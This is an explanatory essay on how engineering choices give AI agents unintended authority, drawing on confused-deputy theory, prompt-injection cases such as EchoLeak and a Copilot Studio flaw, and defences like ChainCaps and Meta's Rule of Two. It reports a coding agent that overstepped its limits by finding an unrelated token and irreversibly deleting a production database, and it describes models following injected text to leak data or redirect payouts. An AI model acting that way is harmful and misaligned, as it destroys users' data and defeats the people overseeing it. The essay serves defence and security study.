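# How ordinary engineering choices in deployed AI systems widen attack surfaces and grant unintended authority

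## How can a system gain authority that nobody meant to give it?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model's output can call tools, and the results of those calls go into the model's next input. With these tools, an agent can search a mailbox, query a database, issue a refund or delete a file. Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may do such things. It is several decades older than language models, and most of the vocabulary for what goes wrong with agents comes from it.

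Engineers often give a system unintended authority for convenience. For example, an engineer connects an agent to a database through an existing account, and the agent gets all of that account's permissions, including some that its job doesn't require and nobody decided to give it. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) described this habit long before such agents existed: "Common programming practice grants excess authority for the sake of functionality." Anyone who can influence the agent can then use its excess authority, and that may include people who have no account at all.

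### The path of a tool call

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who types "show me all employee salaries" into a company assistant. The employee is not allowed to read the human-resources database, but the assistant is, because it also does administrative work.

The assistant's software sends the model the employee's message, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that sets out the arguments it takes. When writing the list, the developer decided whether the database tool would accept any query or only return one employee's holiday balance.

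The model answers with text, and part of that text may be a tool call. The sample call in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is a weather lookup, which consists of an identifier, the tool's name and an input with a city and a unit of temperature. The call has no effect outside the model until the developer's code acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code takes the name and the arguments out of the call, runs the matching function and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model produces an output with no call in it. The developer therefore also has to decide whether the code runs every call that arrives or adds a step first, such as a question to the user or an admissibility check (a test, before an action runs, of whether the rules allow it in the present state). The basic loop in Anthropic's documentation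 runs the tools without such a step, so it is up to the developer to add one.

The function an agent calls often runs on someone else's server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. In its July announcement of a new version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. The standard makes the host, the application the user has open, responsible for consent and security policy. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and servers get only the context they need. This helps privacy, but it also means that a server receives a call without the text that led to it. The July version puts the tool's name in a header, so a gateway on the network can allow or refuse a call without opening the message. A rule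 based only on the name has to allow or block every call to a tool called "query", whether the query is about holidays or salaries.

Finally, the code needs a credential that the database will accept, such as a password, key or token. Someone chose the scope of the token or key, which is the set of operations it allows, and whether the credential would be the employee's own or belong to a shared account for the agent. In the salary example, it belongs to the agent's account. The database checks that this account may read salaries and returns them. The request need not include the employee's name.

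*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of authorizing an agent's actions to the separation between the parties involved. A conventional application bases access decisions on the logged-in user. With an agent, the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

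### Permission and authority

The employee has no permission to read the salaries, and yet she can get them. The computer scientists Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), have a pair of words for this. A permission is an access right that the system has on record, and it settles what a program may do to the things it can reach directly. Authority takes in every effect the program can cause, including effects that it gets by way of other programs. Their example is a Unix file, /etc/passwd. A program that they name Alice has permission to read the file, and a program named Bob does not. But Bob can exchange messages with Alice. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although the system's records contain no such permission. (These definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later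 proposed formal ones.)

An administrator can look up Bob's permissions in a table, but Bob's authority also depends on how Alice behaves, which isn't recorded there. Miller and Shapiro point out that one can still find a safe upper limit on that authority by ignoring behaviour and assuming that whatever could pass along a permitted path will do so. Someone who knows the code of the programs in between can often set a tighter limit. This is mostly impossible when Alice is a language model, because nobody can tell from a model's code what it will do with a given message. Unless a more predictable program stands between the model and its tools, one has to use the cautious limit and assume that anyone who can get text to the agent may be able to reach whatever the agent can reach.

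Combining tools can also give a system authority that nobody intended. In a March post on the labels that describe a tool's behaviour, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) note that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else is in the session. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and each server's developer may have set sensible permissions without seeing the combination.

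Miller and Shapiro give other everyday examples of excess authority. A game of Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the operating systems they discuss, it runs with all of the user's authority and could go through the user's email, "playing only within the rules of your system". They also compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names, and since the user might name any file, the program must be able to read and write everything the user can. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. A typical tool call works like cp. Its arguments are strings, such as a customer number or a file path, so the code behind the tool needs a credential broad enough for any string it might legitimately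 receive.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic case of a program using such broad authority for the wrong person is from the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler collect these in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave the compiler its own permission, a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its home directory. SYSX also held the billing information, in a file called BILL.

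A customer learned the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

No access check failed, because the system checked only the compiler, which had the right to write in SYSX, and not the customer, who had no right to touch BILL. Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and could not find one. Making the compiler reject file names in other directories would have removed a useful feature. The programmers could not have made it reject names in SYSX, because the directory's name did not exist when they wrote that code, and somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there anyway. A special rule for BILL would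 have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. The code for debugging output was correct when they wrote it, and in Hardy's account it became wrong when the engineers added the license. To notice that, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It ran with both the customer's authority and the authority of its license, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred a design in which programs hold capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and the customer would give it another for the output file, so there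 would be no bare file name to misuse.

The story gave security the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate power that someone leads into using it for a party who lacks that power. Ambient authority makes this likely. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user" and compares it to doors without keys, which open by themselves when the right person walks up. A program with ambient authority uses it in every request it makes, whoever the request is for. Keys help because a program can keep a separate one for each purpose, but a program that tries every key until the door opens has the same problem as the compiler.

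### Three principles from 1975

Thirteen years before Hardy's note, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms and presented them more as warnings than as absolute rules. Three of the principles come up often in work on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The home files license broke this principle because the compiler needed access to one file and got access to a whole directory. A license for STAT alone would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT and wiped out the statistics. Hardy makes this point to anyone who tries to do without capabilities. Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether "least privilege"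 means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous.

Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Tymshare's operating system checked the request to open BILL, but it identified the source as the compiler, even though a customer had chosen the file.

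They were also suspicious of designs that reuse the result of an earlier check for speed, because the authority may have changed since. This is one form of the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between checking a fact and acting on it. If a manager approves a payment in the morning and withdraws the approval at noon, an agent that relies on the morning's check will still pay in the afternoon.

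The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless a listed condition permits it. Mistakes in a list of permissions tend to cause refusals, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that may go unnoticed throughout normal use. MCP follows this principle in its tool labels, where a tool with no label counts as potentially destructive. But the maintainers concede that client programs vary in how strictly they honour that default.

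### Why a language model is easy to confuse

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence it or take something from it. In Hardy's compiler, one such point was the argument that named the debugging file. For an agent that reads email and web pages, every message and every page is such a point.

Reading is dangerous for an agent because of prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. David C thinks it is dangerous to treat this as a variety of SQL injection, as many security engineers do. In SQL injection, an older attack, text from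 a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can stop it because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart whatever the data contains. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in it.

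A sentence carries no record of who is entitled to what. Hardy's compiler received the customer's file name as a separate argument, which a programmer could have labelled. In a model's input, the developer's rules, the employee's question and a stranger's email form one run of text. The resulting tool call contains an action and its arguments, but nothing that reliably shows which of the three prompted it. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls some of the text could do as much harm as one with direct access to the agent's tools.

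### An old problem with known remedies?

Some security engineers attribute this problem to missing authorization checks rather than to the model. Quarkslab, a security firm, built a small medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history using a patient number supplied by the model. A logged-in patient could get other people's records by asking for them. A stricter system prompt blocked the direct request, but an instruction injected into a document bypassed it. Quarkslab then made the tool check the requested number against the logged-in patient, and the same kind of injection retrieved nothing. The firm concluded that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, so it is poor evidence of how easily current models can be manipulated. The main advantage of the fix is that it doesn't depend on the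 model.

That argument is right about the salary example. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* formally defines a confused deputy as a case where the agent accesses a resource that the user has no recorded permission to access, and succeeds because the agent has one. A tool that checks the user's permission catches every such case, provided that it gets the user's identity from the login and not from the model.

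But the check does not help when injected content misuses access that the user rightfully has. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent that such content steers toward an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Suppose the medical assistant could also send email, and a document led it to send the patient's own record to a stranger. The patient number would match the login, (user, resource) would be in R, and Quarkslab's repaired tool would hand over the record. To stop this, a system has to take account of where the instruction came from or limit where the record may go. Those are access-control measures too, but they go beyond the check that most applications already have.

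David C says engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the problem. Surapani and colleagues grant that none of the underlying principles is new, but they see novelty in the combination of a planner whose choices are probabilistic, several parties with a claim on it, tools it discovers while running, and outside content that influences its decisions. The diagnosis is hardly in dispute, since even the Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) own security guidance lists the confused deputy problem first among its attacks.

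The audit that Hardy described shows the practical difference. With patience, someone at Tymshare could have gone through every place where the compiler wrote a file and decided whose authority it should use there. An agent's developer can audit the code of each tool in the same way, but nobody can audit all the sentences that might lead the model to call one.

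## Why do tool permissions allow more than the task needs?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential and found an API token (a key that lets a program use an online service) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, accepted it for every operation, including deleting storage volumes. The agent used it to delete a volume with a single request,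 apparently to fix the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups.

The next day, a Saturday, firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

This case involved no attacker and no prompt injection, and by Crane's account nobody asked for a deletion. The agent made one bad guess and acted on it with authority that nobody had meant to give it.

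### Three companies' choices

PocketOS had left the token in a file that the agent could read, on a machine where the agent could also send requests to the internet. Some people on social media told Crane that he had allowed the agent too much access. *Gone in 9 seconds*, in Information Age, quoted his reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Crane was right that the agent had no permission to delete volumes, since no record gave it that right. But he was wrong about its authority, because it could reach a token that carried the right. Crane also wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and that Railway's procedure for creating it gave no warning.

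Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertised guardrails that can stop commands that would alter or destroy a production environment, but they did not stop this command. The agent apparently also had written rules, including one against destructive commands in git (the program that keeps versions of source code) unless the user asks for them. Such a rule is only more text in the model's input, and this one did not mention hosting companies. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement by the time Tom's Hardware reported on the aftermath in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

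When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced an apology, "I guessed instead of verifying," which he presents as a confession. Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, pointed out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and that agents tend to appease their users. The apology is therefore poor evidence of why the agent made the call. The token and the missing safeguards are undisputed and matter more.

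Railway had decided that its API would delete volumes immediately, without confirmation. Deletions made in its web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. A customer had apparently lost a volume through the API eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only dashboard deletions.

Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the request carried a valid token, so the API did what it would have done for any deployment script. Crane claimed that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, which made each one "effectively root" (able to do anything). Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that the one in the request had the broadest scope available, but he conceded that the process for creating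 tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

Each of them is partly right. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, an account token can do anything its owner can do on Railway, a workspace token works for one team's projects, and a project token works in a single environment of one project. So customers could confine a token to one environment, contrary to what Crane wrote. But these types limit only where a token works, not what it can do there. Neither Abdelwahab nor the documentation mentions a token that can only change domains. The domain work presumably concerned the live site, so even a project token might have worked in the environment that held the database. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a post on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether a token could be limited to reading and learned that tokens inherit the user's access.

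On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, and Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science. Crane had concluded that the backups were gone because Railway kept them in the volume itself, and Railway's documentation warned, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and according to Abdelwahab, the API deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The three-month gap described in Crane's earlier post was therefore temporary.

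Railway then changed the API so that volume deletions made through it also wait for 48 hours, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) reported on 1 May. Abdelwahab wrote that the company had delayed the deletion of backups as well. In November, Railway gave workspace administrators the ability to see and revoke workspace tokens, which until then only a token's creator could do (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). The delay does not narrow a token's scope. An agent with the same token could still request the same deletion, but people would have two days to notice and undo it. In its *Access groups* documentation, Railway tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to an administrator's access.

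### How permissions outgrow the task

The PocketOS token is an extreme case of an ordinary problem, excessive permissions. This is the fifth entry in *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to systems built on MCP. A file tool, for example, gets access to the user's whole home directory when it needs one project folder. A tool for summarizing email can also send and delete it. The catalogue requires documented evidence that someone has carried out each threat, in a laboratory or a real system, so it shows that these threats can happen but not how often they do.

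One cause is that users grant access before they know everything the agent will be asked to do, so the scopes have to cover the most demanding task that might come up. When a user connects an agent to a service, the service typically shows a consent page with a list of scopes, and the agent then holds a token with those scopes for the rest of the session. Railway's own MCP server works roughly this way. Abdelwahab explains that the user picks the workspaces and projects the agent may reach at the time of consent. Suppose a developer wants an agent to read error logs in the morning and perhaps change a setting in the afternoon. If the developer approves both at the start, the agent can change settings all morning while it reads logs, which may contain text that outsiders wrote. Railway makes these tokens short-lived, which limits how long a stolen one is useful but does not reduce what the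 agent can do while the token is valid.

Consent given for one program can also be applied to another. Shen and colleagues describe MCP servers that act as go-betweens for another company's service and use a single identity with it, whichever program is making the request. Once the user has agreed, the service may record this in a browser cookie and skip the consent page next time, even if the request comes from a different program. The go-between is then a confused deputy, because it can use consent meant for one program to act for another. They recommend that the go-between keep its own list of the programs each user has approved and check it before passing on a request.

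A second cause is that tools come in bundles. An MCP server gives the model its full list of tools when the agent connects, so someone who connects a server to read a calendar may also get its tools for inviting guests and cancelling meetings. An agent connected to several servers has all of their tools, although any one task needs only a few. Shen and colleagues note that anyone who manipulates the agent gets the use of all those tools too. In one of their scenarios, a customer-service bot can create, read, change and delete records in a company's customer database when its job only requires reading. A customer could then use a well-chosen message to get the bot to issue refunds that nobody approved.

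Permissions also pile up over time. Shen and colleagues describe a server that starts with read access to a company's source code on GitHub. It is given write access for a new feature, and when the company later drops the feature, the write access stays because removing it is nobody's job. Shen and colleagues suggest that permissions expire after, say, 90 days and that someone regularly compare the permissions a server holds with those it has used. Both suggestions require a list of the access already granted, and until November a Railway administrator could not get one for workspace tokens.

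Somebody granted all of the access described so far on purpose, even if too generously, but the credential that the PocketOS agent used was not on any list of its tools. Developers keep keys and passwords in configuration files and environment variables (settings that the operating system hands to each program it starts), and an MCP server often runs with the rights of the person who launched it. If one of the agent's tools can read files, the agent can therefore get any secret that person can read. Coding agents usually also have a tool that runs arbitrary commands, so an administrator can learn very little about their authority from the list of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools in Railway's MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" holds only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent bypassed every interface that Railway had designed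 for agents and wrote to the API directly.

### Tools without a check on their arguments

In June, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined what happens to each call when an agent does keep to its listed tools. The audit covered the source code of three widely used open-source frameworks for building agents (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It checked whether the default code compares the argument values in each call the model produces with a policy before the call runs, and refuses the call if the policy does not cover those values.

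None of them did, though all of them limit which tools exist for the agent, a control that Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating (it has little to do with Hardy's capabilities). In LangChain and LangGraph, the code looks up the tool by the name in the model's output, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but by default these functions can't block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it whatever arguments the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends the model a message saying so and doesn't record a security event. Both frameworks let developers add a human approval step, but developers have to build it themselves.

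The Stripe toolkit has two further controls: a list of permitted actions, and restricted keys that limit what the toolkit can do in the merchant's Stripe account. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency and customer as the model wrote them. Checking the format doesn't help here, because an attacker's account number is correctly formatted too, like the merchant's.

Mellafe Zuvic tested this in practice with a LangChain agent for an imaginary merchant. The agent had one tool for issuing refunds and another for changing the account that receives the merchant's payouts. The test involved no real money, and it replaced the live model with a fixed output of the kind a manipulated model might produce. That output contained a call to send the payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code ran the call, and the account changed. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through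 ScopeGate, a checking program described in the same paper, and it refused the call because the account was not on the merchant's list. A companion test on LlamaIndex showed the same gap.

Because the output was fixed, the test shows what the frameworks do with a bad call but doesn't measure how often a model makes one. In a separate simulation of a payment agent, two inexpensive models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials when the injected text resembled a routine finance department message. Stronger models may well do better, but companies that run many agents have a reason to choose cheap models.

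The audit covered particular versions of public code, but not Stripe's remote server, which may add its own checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not report the gap as a vulnerability, since the frameworks' documentation leaves this check to the developer. That is partly reasonable, because LangChain cannot determine which accounts belong to a merchant, and someone at the merchant has to list them. But a framework could block a payment tool from running until the developer supplied that list, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require. With the present defaults, an agent without the check still works in demonstrations, so a developer who forgets it may not notice.

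### Harmless tools in a harmful order

Even a careful check of every call can miss harm that comes from the order of the calls. If a reviewer has examined and approved each of an agent's fifteen tools individually, that still leaves 210 (15 × 14) ordered pairs of different tools and 2,730 ordered sequences of three that the reviewer hasn't examined. Most are harmless, but opening the payroll file and then sending an email may not be, even though doing so in the opposite order is fine.

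*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps send out salary information that was supposed to stay inside the company. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering and stress that it can happen in ordinary work without an attacker. Quarkslab's remedy of checking the user's rights would not help, because the user in this example is allowed to read the salaries and to send email.

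Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used malicious files in public GitHub repositories to make a developer's assistant use a second tool to take data out of private repositories. Jiang and colleagues cite ChainFuzzer, a testing program that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools across 19 of the 20 real agent applications it examined.

Nobody can review all the sequences in advance, because the model decides on the next call only after seeing the result of the last one. ChainCaps therefore attaches the restriction to the data. Every piece of data that enters the system gets a budget, which is the set of sinks it may still reach (a sink here is a destination such as the user's screen, a folder or a web address). When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the budget of the output is

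*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that the tool's output may ever have. The symbol ∩ means that only the sinks common to all the sets remain. Suppose the salaries may go only to the screen, while the industry figures may go to the screen or into an email, and the summarizing tool allows both. The only sink common to all three sets is the screen, so the user can read the summary and the agent cannot email it. Further processing cannot restore the lost sink, since an intersection never adds anything. Jiang and colleagues prove from this that, unless someone has explicitly granted an exception, data can reach a sink only if every source that contributed to it permitted that sink from the start.

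Once the model has read the salaries, anything it writes afterwards might draw on them, and no outside program can determine whether it did. ChainCaps therefore treats all later output as if it did. It keeps a budget for the model's whole context, narrows that budget with each new piece of data, and applies it to everything the model produces from then on. The guarantee therefore covers paraphrased text, but one confidential file can also prevent an agent from sending an unrelated email an hour later. A signed one-time exception can release a particular item to a particular sink, but somebody has to decide to issue it.

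Jiang and colleagues built ChainCaps as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither the model nor the servers had to change. They tested it with five models on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 harmless, and ran everything three times. Without ChainCaps, between 25% and 68% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model; with it, between 0% and 4.8% did. The agents completed all of the harmless tasks without ChainCaps and 96% to 100% of them with it. The proxy added a negligible delay, with a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The tasks deliberately concentrate on harmful sequences, so the success rates without protection don't show how often such attacks would succeed in an ordinary office. The models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, are no longer the newest, but this matters less than in most tests because the proxy blocks the attacks.

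The harmless tasks were also fairly easy for the method. On a harder set, the false alarm rate was 45%, and it fell to 20% when the proxy reset the context budget at the start of each task. Most of the attacks that still got through used the command line, where the proxy cannot track how data moves, for example by writing a script to run later. The PocketOS deletion also went through the command line and was not a data leak, so ChainCaps addresses a different part of the problem.

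The largest drawback of ChainCaps is the work of writing its rules. Someone has to write a manifest for every tool, recording which sinks the tool can reach, what budget its data starts with and how much of that budget its output keeps. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests, and the agents finished every harmless task. When people wrote the manifests from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks, again with no loss of harmless tasks. With what Jiang and colleagues call naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of the attacks, and half of the harmless tasks failed.

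### The case for broad grants

That last figure helps to explain why engineers grant more permissions than a task needs. An agent is useful because it can work out its own steps, but a developer who does not know those steps cannot list the permissions they require. If the list is too short, the agent stops halfway through a task and somebody has to find out why. In the comparison of manifests, the naive ones blocked legitimate work and still let most attacks through. The experts' manifests caused no failures, so tight limits do not have to interrupt tasks. But most teams do not have an expert to write a manifest for every tool, and they can grant broad access in a minute.

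Developers also notice missing access much sooner than excess access, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. An agent that lacks a permission fails on the first day, in front of the person who set it up. Crane's token worked for the domains, and the rest of its scope had no visible effect until April. So developers have a steady reason to widen permissions and hardly any to narrow them. Railway's procedure for creating tokens also encouraged wider permissions. Abdelwahab admits that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required.

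Asking the user to approve each sensitive call would avoid the need to predict permissions, but it can cause approval fatigue, which Shen and colleagues list among their threats. People who see many requests get used to approving them without reading, and can approve a dangerous one along with the routine ones. A single broad approval at the start spares the user these interruptions. It is also simpler for a company like Railway to run an API that treats every valid token the same, and years of deployment scripts depend on that behaviour.

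These are good reasons to give an agent more room in a test system, where a mistake does little harm. They are much weaker for operations that destroy data or move money, which most tasks never need. Narrowing the agent's own permissions is also not enough if it can find other credentials. The PocketOS agent's credential for the staging environment did not work. A person would probably have asked a colleague, but the agent searched the files it could read and found a token that worked.

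## How does input handling let outside text direct an agent's actions?

The PocketOS agent did its damage without anyone directing it. To direct an agent, an outsider has to get text into the model's input, and the usual way of building that input makes this easy.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's software assembles the model's input. The software keeps a list of messages and marks each one with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the request, assistant for the model's output, and tool for the results of tool calls. Before every call to the model, it turns the whole list into a single string, along with the tool descriptions, any documents that a search has retrieved and, with many coding agents, instruction files from the project folder. The roles remain only as text in that string, and the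 model has learned to take them into account most of the time. The software sends everything again in each round, so a hostile sentence in a search result from the first round is still in the input when the model chooses its tenth tool call.

Developers accept this because an agent that ignored everything it read would be of little use. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, points out that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they also follow instructions written by strangers.

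### Ways in and ways out

Convenience features determine whose text gets into the input. Automatic retrieval searches for documents that match the user's question, so an outsider only has to write something that matches. An assistant that reads incoming mail accepts text from anyone who knows the address. A coding agent that loads a project's configuration files takes instructions from whoever last edited them, and one that loads tool descriptions from someone else's server takes instructions from whoever runs it. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) mentions email signatures and product reviews as other places to hide an instruction.

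The ways an agent can send data out are harder to notice. A tool that sends email is an obvious one, but Willison counts anything that can make a web request, including loading an image or offering the user a link. When an application displays an image from an outside server, it sends that server the image's full address, including any data the model has put in it. A link does the same once somebody clicks on it. A developer who turns on image previews is probably thinking about how the answers will look, not about giving the agent permission to send data to strangers.

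### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees, even if the employee never opened the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, the retrieval system puts the email into the model's input together with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then lead Copilot to include confidential details in the address of an image. The employee's application fetches the image automatically, which sends those details to the outsider.

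Microsoft had given Copilot a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email read like normal business correspondence and got past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The list of approved domains for images included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

The flaw arose because Copilot was designed to put strangers' emails and confidential files into the same input, and it also loaded images without asking. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of the input in certain contexts. Excluding those messages avoids the mixing, but Copilot may then miss a relevant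 email from a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. This claim is doubtful because the theft was a demonstration and Willison lists similar demonstrations against working products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the product.

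When one route for stealing data is blocked, attackers can look for another. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) described SearchLeak, which could extract mail and files after the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft domain. On 3 December, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, three more flaws that let an unread email make Copilot leak its user's data. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed a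 similar flaw a year earlier.

### A form in Copilot Studio

Companies use Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, to build their own agents. In 2026, Microsoft and the security firm Capsule Security disclosed a flaw in it, catalogued as CVE-2026-21520. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, text typed into a SharePoint form field could override the agent's instructions, and company data could then leave through an email action connected to the agent. The safeguards detected the leak but didn't block it. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) notes that Capsule found the same kind of problem in Salesforce's Agentforce, where the text entered through public forms.

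The design choice was to feed form submissions to an agent that could also read company data and send email. Microsoft and Salesforce have both patched their products. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-21520*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, but customers should still check what sensitive data they have stored in their agents and connections. A patch can block this particular attack, but customers still have to decide whether an agent that reads a public form should be able to send email at all.

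MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* classifies the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralize special elements in a command. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection applies here too, because an ordinary sentence asking for customer records contains no such elements.

### Willison's condition and the Rule of Two

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker might have written, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people who connect their own tools to avoid it entirely.

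Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that developers give an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. An agent may also switch which two properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and losing its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

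An email assistant that reads a user's inbox meets two parts of Willison's condition, because the inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers. The ability to send email meets the third. Meta considers three ways to make such an assistant safer. It could read mail only from trusted senders, though a trusted colleague may well forward a stranger's message. It could run without real data, but it would then be of little use as an email assistant. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft.

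That last option is the most practical, but EchoLeak shows that it is easy to misapply. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a developer who looked only at its list of tools would have concluded that it couldn't communicate externally. The rule also has to cover whatever the application does when it displays an answer.

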